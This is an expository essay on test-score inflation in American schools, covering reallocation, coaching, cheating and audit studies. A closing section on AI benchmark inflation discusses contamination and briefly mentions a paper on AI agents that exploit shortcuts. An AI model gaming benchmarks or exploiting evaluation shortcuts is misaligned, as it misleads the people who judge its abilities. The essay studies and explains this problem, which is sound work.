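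Teachers can also reallocate time. A primary school might take an hour a week from science and give it to maths because only maths counts. The pupils learn more maths, so the gain in maths scores is real, but they learn less science. Koretz doesn't treat this as inflating maths scores, although the scores don't show that the whole school is improving.

Shifting teaching time within a subject is more of a problem. A maths teacher may drop a topic that never comes up in the test and spend longer on one that always does. Her pupils are better off if the dropped topic was trivial, but if it was important, their scores will rise more than their command of maths.

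Alignment means matching lessons to the test and to the state's standards, the official list of what pupils should learn. Officials generally encourage it, but a school that aligns its lessons has to cut something to make room, so Koretz's 2015 paper treats alignment as a form of reallocation. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz argues that aligning a test with the standards isn't enough to prevent inflation. One reason is that people who use scores care about more than the standards. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, and who wants the same mathematics from all of them even when those places had different standards.

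Coaching teaches narrow details of the test, such as its usual layouts and marking rules, or tricks for eliminating wrong answers. Koretz gives the example of a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras' theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who has memorised those numbers can double them to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 6 and 8, but this won't help her if the other sides are 4 and 7. Coaching can occasionally make a score more accurate, such as when the format is so strange that capable pupils would otherwise do badly, but Koretz thinks it usually inflates scores or wastes time.

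The remaining response is cheating, and all of the gain from it is inflation.

*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists triage, the practice of concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark, as an unintended effect. Teachers have a reason to do this if their school's rating depends on how many pupils pass. Those pupils may learn more, but the pass rate will rise faster than average achievement.

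Koretz's account of inflation can be put as a simple formula. He treats a test as a bundle of elements, which include the content and also things like the format. Let $\Delta p_i$ be a pupil's improvement on element $i$, $t_i$ its weight in the test score, and $w_i$ its importance to the conclusion that people draw from the score. Then

$$\text{inflation}=\sum_i (t_i-w_i)\,\Delta p_i.$$

Reallocation inflates a score when teachers favour content that carries more weight in the test than it deserves. Pupils have learned that content, but their score exaggerates how much they know of the rest. With coaching, they may not have learned even the tested content. Format deserves no weight ($w_i = 0$), so any improvement that comes from knowing the format is inflation.

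### The multitask problem

Even honest teachers can inflate scores by responding sensibly to their incentives. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measurable tasks, the employee shifts effort towards them, and the employer may end up worse off than with a flat wage. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the University of Chicago economist Derek Neal applies this reasoning to schools. He stresses that officials see the scores but little of what teachers do to produce them.

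Suppose a subject consists of four equally important skills and a class has 100 hours to learn them. Its level in each skill is the square root of the hours it spends on that skill, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The test covers only two of the skills.

| Teaching plan | Hours on each tested skill | Hours on each untested skill | Test average | Average over all four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
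| Even split of 100 hours | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| All 100 hours on tested skills | 50 | 0 | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| All of 200 hours on tested skills | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Moving all the teaching hours to the tested skills raises the test average by 41% and lowers average achievement by 29%. If the pressure also made the school double its teaching hours, average achievement would only return to its original level, while the test average would be twice its original level.

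Adding the missing skills to the test only partly solves the problem if they carry little weight. A teacher gets the highest score by giving each skill hours in proportion to the square of its weight. If the weights are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the two heavily weighted skills get about 47 hours each and the others about 3 each. The weighted test score is then 5.83 and the true average is 4.29, so the score still rises while achievement falls.

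This example shows that scores can rise a lot while achievement falls, even when every pupil answers every question honestly. The tradeoff is less severe in real classrooms, because practice with fractions also helps with algebra and most teachers care about more than the test. A school that had been using its time badly could raise both scores and achievement.

### How predictable state tests are

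Teachers can favour the tested material only if they can guess what it will be. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined how easy that was in New York and Massachusetts, using maths tests from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58% of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts test covered 90%. A New York teacher who noticed the pattern could have skipped about two-fifths of the standards without lowering her pupils' scores.

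The problem is worse than these percentages suggest, because some standards get far more weight than others. In New York, questions about the angles that a line makes when it crosses parallel lines came up six times in four years, while the standard on expressing the same information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs was never tested. Koretz points out that nothing in the maths curriculum indicated that the state considered angles more important than graphs. In the eighth-grade English test, about 12% of the points went to interpreting characters, plot, setting and theme, and about 2% to judging whether information and ideas were valid and accurate.

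The items testing a single standard could also be very similar. One New York standard required pupils to apply percentages to problems such as taxes, sale prices, interest and tips. Of the 12 items the state set on it in five years, 11 gave a starting amount and a percentage. The pupil had to multiply them and, in some items, add the result to the starting amount or subtract it from that amount. A pupil who had drilled these two routines could get almost every item right without knowing how to find the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 25% discount.

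Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as $3.2\times10^5$ and $4.6\times10^5$. Over four years, four of the five items on this standard gave four such numbers and asked which was largest. Koretz gives a rule that always works, which is to choose the number whose small raised figure is largest and, if two tie, the one with the larger figure in front. A pupil can follow it without knowing what an exponent is. New York published all its items after using them once, so anyone could find such patterns.

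In *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) looked for signs that schools had taken the opportunity these findings show, by analysing results on individual items from three states' maths and reading tests. Pupils did better on items about standards that had made up a larger share of the test in earlier years. Teaching to the test would produce this result, but so would test designers favouring the topics that teachers already taught most. The first explanation is more persuasive alongside the many surveys Koretz cites, in which teachers reported dropping untested content and copying the test's formats in their lessons.

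Tests are predictable partly because of money and politics. Adapting an old item costs less than inventing a new one, and Koretz says that unpredictable high-stakes tests can provoke intense protests from parents and teachers. But testing experts also make tests predictable on purpose, for reasons that are good when nobody has a stake in the result.

### Why one test does two jobs badly

Officials usually want a state test both to measure how achievement changes from year to year and to give teachers a reason to teach well. Neal argues that the features that help a test measure change also make it a poor way to motivate teachers.

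If fifth-graders in Chicago took an entirely new test in 2011 and another in 2012, and the average score fell, the results alone couldn't show whether the pupils knew less or the second test was harder. Test makers therefore need to know in advance how difficult some of the items are, so they either try items out beforehand or repeat some from one test to the next. These repeated items, called anchor items, often make up 20% or more of a test. Test makers are usually advised to choose anchor items that resemble the whole test in miniature. This makes comparisons between years more accurate, but it also makes last year's test a very good guide to what will be on this year's.

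Formats become predictable for a similar reason. Most modern tests rely on item response theory, a set of statistical models that assume, among other things, that a stronger pupil has a better chance than a weaker one on every item. Test makers try out new items and tend to discard those that break this pattern. When a format survives, they have good reason to write more items like it. They also give their writers detailed specifications to keep the test consistent, and coaches can use old papers to work out much of what those specifications contain.

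Neal draws evidence from the US exam for certified public accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the section's content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the examiners changed the computer format but made no significant change to the content. The pass rate fell by more than a tenth, then partly recovered in 2012. The accountants' institute told the public that "an increase in passing rates simply means that candidates are better prepared." Neal agrees that they were better prepared, but suggests that much of the preparation was for the format. One coaching company said its new software exactly copied the new exam's software.

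Tens of thousands of people sit at least one section of the exam each quarter, so chance can't explain the swings. The mix of candidates may have changed, though, particularly if some hurried to sit the exam before the new format arrived. An unfamiliar screen may also have made the 2011 candidates look worse than they were. Even so, the fall is hard to explain unless candidates' scores depended on their familiarity with the format.

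Neal proposes two separate tests. One would track achievement over time, with consistent items and no stakes. The other would carry the stakes, and its items would be new each year and vary widely in format. Nobody could compare its scores from one year to the next, but Neal argues that this wouldn't matter. Officials could still group pupils who had started at a similar level, rank them by their results on that year's test, and reward the teachers whose pupils ranked highest. University lecturers do something similar when they write a new exam each year and grade on a curve.

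The plan has drawbacks. Individual pupils' results on the high-stakes test would be less reliable, as Neal acknowledges, although averaging over many pupils would reduce this problem when the results are used to judge teachers. Teachers who compete for rank also have less reason to share good lessons with each other. Test writers might also be unable to keep inventing truly different items. If they fell back on standard specifications, Neal expects that coaches would soon work out those specifications, even if the bank of items were very large.

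### Small effects on the SAT

If coaching exploits predictable tests, it should raise SAT scores, but the gains claimed by the SAT's large, decades-old coaching industry don't measure the effect of coaching. Zehr (2001) reported in *Education Week* that some companies claimed average improvements of more than 100 points, and *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (Briggs, 2001) reports that some private tutors claimed over 200. Derek Briggs told Zehr that "a gain is different from an effect." Pupils who take the SAT a second time often do better without any coaching, because they are older and have already had a full rehearsal.

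Estimates of how much coaching raises SAT scores are much smaller when studies use good comparison groups. DerSimonian and Laird (1983), in *Evaluating the Effect of Coaching on SAT Scores*, pooled the published studies and found that the choice of comparison explained much of their disagreement. Studies that compared coached pupils with national averages produced effects four to five times as large as studies with matched or randomly assigned groups, which put the effect at about 10 points. *SAT Coaching*, a review on Jeff Kaufman's website, describes later analyses that adjusted for differences between coached and uncoached pupils and found effects of 21 and 27 points. Each of the SAT's two sections is scored out of 800.

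Not everyone accepts these figures. Kaufman notes that the College Board, which supplied the data behind the 27-point estimate, has a good deal invested in the belief that its test resists coaching. *Redux*, from FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, describes a study by a researcher named Kaplan, who estimated that coaching raised maths scores alone by 63 points, after allowing for a 15-point rise in a control group. A particularly good course may well beat the average, though most of the controlled evidence still points to a real but small effect.

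The small effects found in studies of SAT coaching don't show that score inflation on state tests must also be small. The studies compare pupils who took a course with pupils who didn't, many of whom also worked through practice papers. A course lasts weeks, while a school can prepare its pupils for a state test all year and for several years running. A school can also cut some maths lessons to make time for others, which an SAT tutor can't do. The College Board designed the SAT to be insensitive to both the school curriculum and short-term preparation, whereas a state test is supposed to respond to teaching. Researchers have sometimes found much more inflation on state tests by using audit tests, which are second tests of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

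Coaching also does less harm in admissions than in schools. Neal points out that if all applicants learn the same tricks, and strong applicants learn them at least as easily as weak ones, everyone's score rises but the ranking stays the same, and the ranking is all an admissions officer needs. Coaching is worse for a state that wants teachers to teach well, because pupils lose lesson time to it every year, whether or not the ranking of schools changes.

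### Cheating in Chicago

A teacher can also raise scores without reallocation or coaching, by correcting the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, made the first systematic estimate of how often this happens. They had every answer pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on Chicago's main tests between 1993 and 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a very small gain or a fall the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as an identical run on many sheets, or pupils missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

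A suspicious jump in scores or a strange pattern of answers can arise by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classrooms with both and subtracted the number they would expect if nobody cheated. Suppose each sign appears in 5% of 1,000 classrooms. If the signs are unrelated when nobody cheats, only two or three classrooms should have both. If 14 do, cheating probably occurred in about 11 or 12 of them.

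They found serious cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4–5% of the total. This is probably an underestimate. When they tested their method by changing six answers on the answer sheets of half the pupils in a class, it caught just over half of the crude alterations and about a third of the careful ones. It also couldn't detect teachers who merely allowed extra time.

Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, let Jacob and Levitt check their method for detecting teachers who cheated. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the district retested 117 classrooms under tight supervision in the spring of 2002. The classes they had judged most likely to have cheated lost 16.2 points in reading within a few weeks, more than the 15 or so points a typical pupil gains in a year. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains in reading and lost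 only 3.3 points in maths. The method could therefore distinguish many good teachers from dishonest ones, which a rule that punished all large gains could not have done.

Teachers cheated more when the stakes rose. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply, but only in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils. It was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Signs of cheating were 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where teachers would have had to alter two different sets of answers.

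Teachers in New York could raise scores more easily, because schools marked their own pupils' Regents exams, which pupils must pass to finish high school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated about 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short of an important cutoff, or about 6% of all exams. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%.

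The kind of cheating found in Chicago was too rare to explain much of the city's overall improvement. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each new case raised a class's scores by two full years, the extra cheating that followed the 1996 reforms would have added only about 0.01 of a school year to the city's reading average, or roughly two school days. Most score inflation in a large system must come from things ordinary teachers do openly.

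### What makes a test coachable

Tests differ greatly in how much they reward preparation that doesn't build the skill. The most coachable ones take a small, predictable sample from a large domain. Koretz (1996), in *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability*, gives the example of a vocabulary test of about 40 words. Anyone who saw the words in advance could learn them in an evening. A quiz on a single algebraic rule is much less coachable because it can cover nearly everything the rule involves, so practising for it is the same as learning the rule. But the tests that governments care about nearly always cover large domains.

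Predictable test items do damage only when people notice the pattern and find a way to use it. New York made this easy by publishing its old items, but even a secret test isn't safe for long if thousands of teachers see it each year and compare notes. The damage also depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn. The scientific notation items could be answered with a two-line recipe that was far simpler than the mathematics. If students can do well on a predictable item only by mastering the skill, predicting it does little harm, provided that the teacher hasn't neglected other material to make time.

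In the 1990s many American reformers hoped to make coaching harmless by replacing multiple-choice questions with essays, experiments and long problems that would be worth teaching to. Koretz doubted in 1996 that this would work, and the accountants' exam gives his doubts some support, because it included written answers and simulations when its pass rates rose and fell. Long tasks make lucky guesses rarer, but they also take more time. A three-hour exam might fit sixty short questions or six long ones. If there are six, each is worth a sixth of the marks, so a teacher who correctly predicts one topic gains far more than she would from predicting one short question.

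## How researchers measured score inflation in schools

John Jacob Cannell, a doctor working in West Virginia in the mid-1980s, found the first widely noticed sign of score inflation in American schools. School officials there said their pupils were above the national average. The state's third-graders ranked at the 65th percentile on a commercial test, but West Virginia had the country's highest share of adults without a college education and some of its lowest college entrance scores. Cannell wondered which states could be below average if West Virginia was above it, so his campaign group, Friends for Education, wrote to all fifty.

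Cannell (1987) reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* that all 32 states with statewide elementary testing were above the national norm, as were 82% of the 3,503 districts whose results he obtained. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on American radio where "all the children are above average".

Everyone can beat the norm because it is the average of an earlier group of pupils. A publisher gives a new test to a sample of pupils, called the norm group, and compares later pupils with that group for eight to ten years. If achievement rises during that time, far more than half of pupils can score above the norm. In 1988, when a study by the Southern Regional Education Board supported Cannell's findings, *Education Week* reported that publishers said this had happened.

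Cannell did not think outdated norms explained the high scores, because Arkansas and Oklahoma had reached about the 60th percentile in the first year of a newly normed test. He blamed unrepresentative norm groups for the high scores and the reuse of questions for their steady rise. When Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of its test with a five-year-old one in 1986, elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. California, Maine and Wisconsin, which used many forms at once or tested a different sample of schools each year, had the only statewide programmes with no gain that year.

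This evidence suggests inflation but can't show how much there was. Washington's new edition had newer norms as well as new questions, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, and three states are too few to prove much about rotating questions. A better check was to compare the gains with results on a test that schools had no reason to prepare for. Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) made this comparison in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, which followed up Cannell's work. Results from the national test, NAEP, did not support the gains of the late 1980s, so they concluded that the gains were partly spurious. The inflation was greater in maths than in reading.

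### How an audit works

An audit compares the gain on a high-stakes test with the gain on an audit test of the same domain over the same period. The two tests have different scales, so researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores are spread:

$$g=\frac{\text{later average}-\text{earlier average}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The estimate of inflation is then $g_{\text{high-stakes}}-g_{\text{audit}}$. Suppose a state's average rises from 200 to 220 on its own test, which has a standard deviation of 40, and from 250 to 253 on an audit test with a standard deviation of 30. The gains are 0.5 and 0.1 standard deviations, so four-fifths of the improvement on the state test did not appear on the audit test. A gain of 0.5 would move a pupil from the middle of the earlier group to about its 69th percentile, while a gain of 0.1 would move the pupil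 only to about the 54th.

This calculation assumes that the two tests cover the same domain, that similar pupils take both, and that effort doesn't change more on one than on the other. Most arguments about audits concern one of these assumptions. Researchers can avoid the problem of different pupils by giving both tests to the same pupils in the same spring and comparing the scores directly.

### One district, two tests

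The best-known audit, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), used both approaches. It took place in a large, poor city district that the researchers promised not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers called Test C. In 1987 it switched to another, Test B, whose norms were seven years newer.

The district published every school's median score in grade equivalents. A grade equivalent of 3.7 is the typical score of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, which was the national median at the time of the district's spring tests. In third-grade maths, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B in 1987. By 1990 the median was back up to about 4.3. Anyone following the published scores would have seen an impressive recovery.

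In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the district's result on the same test in 1986. When they converted the scores to newer norms, the median was 3.7, six months below the current score on Test B.

These results could have occurred even if pupils knew as much maths in 1990 as in 1986. If teachers had been preparing pupils for Test C in 1986 and for Test B in 1990, each test would have overstated what pupils knew while it was in use. Koretz and colleagues also checked whether the district's population had changed. Scores on Test C tended to fall more in schools whose minority enrolment grew, but the average had hardly changed across the district, so this couldn't explain the overall fall.

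The gap between the two tests varied widely among schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Another five did slightly better on Test C. Test B's scale exaggerates differences among the highest scores, but ranking schools by their published results would still be risky with gaps this uneven.

### What the parallel form missed

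The researchers also had some pupils take a parallel form of Test B, with different questions written to the same specifications, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the parallel form should have been lower if pupils weren't trying on a test that didn't count, or if teachers had taught them the exact questions on the official form. Recent practice could have raised them. The two sets of scores agreed to within one academic month.

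Other pupils took an alternate test that the researchers had written. It covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Unfamiliar formats can make a test harder for anyone, so the researchers first gave both tests to pupils in two other districts that did not use Test B and worked out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the audited district scored seven months lower in maths on the alternate test than on Test B.

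| Second test | What it shared with Test B | Maths result compared with Test B | Reading result compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | Content and format | 1 month lower | 1 month lower |
| Alternate test | Content | 7 months lower | 3 months lower |
| Old Test C, on newer norms | Subject and multiple-choice format | 7 months lower | About the same |

Each row compares scores from one group of pupils who took both tests. The maths gaps are 15 percentile points on the alternate test and 16 on Test C.

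New questions written to the same specification as Test B's therefore failed to reveal the inflation. Pupils had probably practised the topics and kinds of question common on both Test B and the parallel form, rather than memorised particular answers. A testing agency that checks its scores only with new forms of its own test can miss more than half a school year of inflation. The parallel-form groups were small, at about 135 pupils each, and stronger than the district as a whole, so the comparison might have missed a modest difference, but probably not a gap of seven months.

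Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, gives an example of such narrow practice in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003). One third-grade test showed three ice cream cones and told pupils to circle one-third of them. The district's practice sheets had the same exercise with three umbrellas. Many pupils who had practised only this exercise could not circle two-thirds of nine ice lolly sticks. Shepard also describes a randomised experiment in which children learned to convert Roman numerals to ordinary ones, or the reverse. Those tested in the opposite direction from their training scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

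The evidence of inflation was weaker in reading. The median school's reading score fell by eight months when Test B arrived, from 3.8 to 3.0, and had recovered only one month by 1990. On Test C, reading scores were four months lower in 1990 than in 1986, much as in maths. But in 1990 pupils did about as well on Test C as on Test B. One plausible explanation is that schools had barely raised reading scores on Test B, so there was little gain to inflate. Koretz and colleagues had expected less inflation in reading because of the earlier comparison with NAEP.

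### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), a test based on the state's own standards. It relied heavily on written answers and came with rewards and penalties for schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the large gains that followed were real. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS in two years, while Kentucky's NAEP scores did not rise at all. Koretz told *Education Week* in 2008 that KIRIS had produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature, even though it was the kind of standards-based test that reformers wanted.

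Kentucky's teachers also doubted the gains. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), they attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but people questioned the gain because the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Scores on an audit test like NAEP can mislead if the mix of pupils who take it changes.

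Texas wrote new questions every year for its test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which provided a large-scale version of the parallel-form check. Students had to pass TAAS to finish high school, and their scores counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared scores on TAAS, the Texas state test, with scores on NAEP, a national test. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, roughly 30% to 40% as much. Even the NAEP gain can't all be credited to the Texas system, since reading scores rose by about the same amount across the country. TAAS had new questions every year, but this did not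 prevent the inflation. Klein and colleagues noted that one year's test looked much like the next in content, wording, graphics and types of question.

The choice of test also affected whether Texas appeared to be narrowing the gap between white and Black pupils, an important political question. On NAEP, the average gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS it was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Some strong pupils may have reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would make the gap look smaller. But that would also have reduced the gains on TAAS, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than those on NAEP.

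Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools with high averages on one of these tests usually had high averages on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. A school's average on TAAS maths, however, was useless for predicting its average on another maths test, with a correlation of 0.02. The researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from these 20 schools, which were not representative of Texas, but they recommended that states audit their tests regularly.

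Later comparisons covering many states have found a smaller average gap. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) cites an earlier study by Ho, which found that gains on state tests in 26 states exceeded those on NAEP by 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005. The paper's own analysis of 2009 to 2024, which excludes periods in which a state changed its test or pass marks, found an average excess of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In Texas in the 1990s, the excess in fourth-grade reading was about 0.09 to 0.17 every two years.

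### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, a longstanding critic of this research, thinks it is wrong about the cause. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he argues that lax security and cheating inflate scores, whatever the stakes. He points out that nearly all the tests in Cannell's survey had no legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought them off the shelf, gave them without outside supervision and often reused the same form for years. South Carolina, for example, sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and sent in outside supervisors, but let teachers look through the commercial test on which the state scored above average.

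This dispute is partly about what "high stakes" means. The researchers whom Phelps criticises counted newspaper rankings of schools and districts as stakes, whereas he counts only consequences written into law or regulations. Whichever definition is better, Cannell's results suggest that test scores can become inflated when officials have nothing to gain but good publicity. Developers of AI models also have a strong interest in good publicity, and their benchmark scores rarely carry legal penalties.

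Phelps tried to separate the effects of stakes and security with Cannell's data from 20 states. He measured inflation as how far a state's scores were above the norm, after adjusting for its NAEP results. States with high-stakes tests had about 6.5 points less inflation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tighter security and rotating questions had no detectable effect. The analysis doesn't show that stakes caused inflation, but it doesn't support Phelps's explanation, lax security, either. Phelps acknowledges that his security measure was poor, because states could choose which of their tests to describe. His stakes measure was also flawed, because he counted whether a state had any high-stakes test, which was usually not the test whose scores he was analysing.

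The parallel form in the 1991 study is better evidence about security. Scores hardly changed when the same pupils took this fresh form under the researchers' control, but they should have dropped if teachers had drilled pupils on leaked questions or corrected their answer sheets. Texas used new questions every year, so old booklets could not have given away the answers. Teachers there gave the test to their own pupils, which left room for cheating, but evidence from Chicago suggests that cheating adds little to the average of a large school system.

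Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, adds that secure high-stakes tests such as the SAT and licensing exams show no inflation. But pass rates on the accountants' exam fell after its format changed, which is some evidence against his claim. Schools also have fewer ways to prepare pupils for the SAT than for a state test. Good security is still useful, but it can't hide a test's recurring patterns.

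Phelps also questions why two different tests should agree. Tests C and B came from different publishers, and the district's curriculum may have changed for good reasons between 1986 and 1990. This is a fair objection to the comparison with Test C. It is less persuasive against the alternate test, which covered the same content as Test B, because scores on it were still seven months lower in maths. The adjustment for difficulty remains open to doubt, since it assumes that pupils in the audited district would have found the unfamiliar formats no harder, relative to Test B, than pupils in the other two districts did.

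*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) checked this objection in Texas using results on individual questions. Differences in the skills and formats tested could explain why fourth-graders gained more on TAAS than on NAEP, but could not explain the trends for eighth-graders. Jacob also found considerable inflation in several states with different testing systems, so the problem wasn't limited to TAAS.

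A high-stakes test may still be misleading even if its content explains the score gains. A gain on TAAS, for example, could fairly measure progress on the Texas standards but exaggerate progress in mathematics as a whole.

Phelps's remaining objection is that pupils don't try hard on tests that don't count. This is a serious problem for comparing levels of achievement, but it matters less for measuring gains. Klein and colleagues point out that if pupils make the same half-hearted effort on NAEP every time, their scores are always too low but the trend is unaffected. In the 1991 study, low effort should have lowered scores on the parallel form as well. Phelps suspects that it didn't because the official test had no real stakes either. That is possible, since the paper says only that people perceived the programme as high-stakes. But a test can put pressure on teachers and administrators without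 making an eight-year-old try much harder.

Part of the gain on a high-stakes test can come from pupils trying harder on it. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, studied Chicago's 1996 reforms, which raised the stakes for pupils and schools. He compared pupils who took the same form of the test before and after the change. After allowing for difficulty, the share of correct answers in reading rose by 3.6 percentage points on the first fifth of the questions and by about 6.7 on the last fifth. Pupils were apparently less likely to give up towards the end. Their new scores may have been more accurate than the old ones, but the part of the gain that came from persistence was not an improvement in reading.

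Some of Phelps's complaints about the 1991 study are still valid. It was a conference paper reporting preliminary findings, and nobody can repeat it exactly because the tests it used remain unnamed. But the evidence for score inflation is strong, because studies with different weaknesses, in several places and with several kinds of test, reached similar conclusions.

### Real gains alongside inflation

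Chicago's pupils did learn something from the city's high-stakes testing policy. Jacob estimates that the policy raised scores on the city's test by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading, compared with other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the Illinois state test, which did not count under the policy, kept rising much as they had before, with no comparable jump.

The maths gains were concentrated in the skills that the city's test emphasised. On identical questions, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as arithmetic and by 1.7 points for more complex ones such as estimation and interpreting data. Calculations with fractions improved by 5.7 points, while word problems with several steps improved very little, if at all. Chicago's children probably did get better at arithmetic, but a parent would have been wrong to conclude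 from the overall score that they had improved as much at solving problems.

Schools also shifted their attention towards maths and reading, the subjects that counted. Science and social studies scores rose too, but the gains in maths and reading were two to four times larger. More pupils went into special education, where many of their scores would not count against the school.

An audit test can also measure the benefits of accountability, because inflation on a state's own test does not directly affect NAEP scores. Phelps cites a study by Linda Winfield in which eighth-graders scored higher in NAEP reading where schools had minimum-competency exams, by 0.29 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.38 for Black pupils. But places that adopt such exams may differ from others in many ways, and Jacob notes that studies with better controls for earlier achievement found no effect from graduation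 exams.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) had a stronger design. Some states already held schools accountable for test scores before the federal law took effect in 2002, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared NAEP trends in these states with trends in states where such accountability was new. If the law worked, scores in the second group should have risen further above their earlier trend than scores in the first. Fourth-grade maths scores did, with an estimated gain of about 0.2 standard deviations by 2007. Eighth-grade maths scores also showed some improvement, especially among low achievers, but there was no sign of a gain in fourth-grade reading. Other changes in the second group of states could have contributed to these results, but inflated scores on state tests could not have, because the study used NAEP scores.

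Even an inflated state test usually contains useful information about progress. Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true two-year trends on state tests and on NAEP, so states that improved more on their own tests generally improved more on NAEP too. But NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, and sampling error accounts for more than half of the variation in states' reported two-year NAEP trends. In some cases, the trend on a state's own test, corrected for its average excess over NAEP and for random error, is a better estimate of the true change on NAEP than the NAEP result.

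## How AI benchmark scores become inflated, and how this is checked

AI researchers have no equivalent of NAEP to check benchmark gains against, but they understand fairly well how a benchmark score can rise faster than a model's ability. The questions may have been in the model's training data. The developer may also have trained the model on questions of the same type, picked the best of many attempts, or tuned the software used to run the model on the benchmark. Most of these practices have a counterpart in schools, though some only loosely.

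### Contamination

Contamination raises scores by letting a model recall answers it has memorised. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's items and has also memorised the answers to one item in five. It gets the memorised fifth right, plus 60% of the rest, and scores 68%. On tasks outside the benchmark it still succeeds 60% of the time, so the eight extra points are inflation.

People post benchmark questions in code repositories, papers and forum threads, and the questions end up in training data. Developers usually search the data for runs of words that match a benchmark and delete what they find. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts, notes that such a search can miss paraphrased items and training sets derived from a benchmark. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on reworded benchmark questions, and its scores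 on those benchmarks matched GPT-4's.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful search. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is much better than matching words, but it covers only the tasks that the team added itself. A model built on someone else's model may already have been trained on the benchmark items in text that the team never saw.

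The closest school counterpart to contamination is a test booklet that leaks, or one that a district reuses for years, as many did in Cannell's time. But a developer can contaminate a model without knowing it, while someone at the school has to open the booklet. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because most developers keep their training data secret. OpenAI found that models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and gave this as one reason for dropping the benchmark.

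### Training on the type of task

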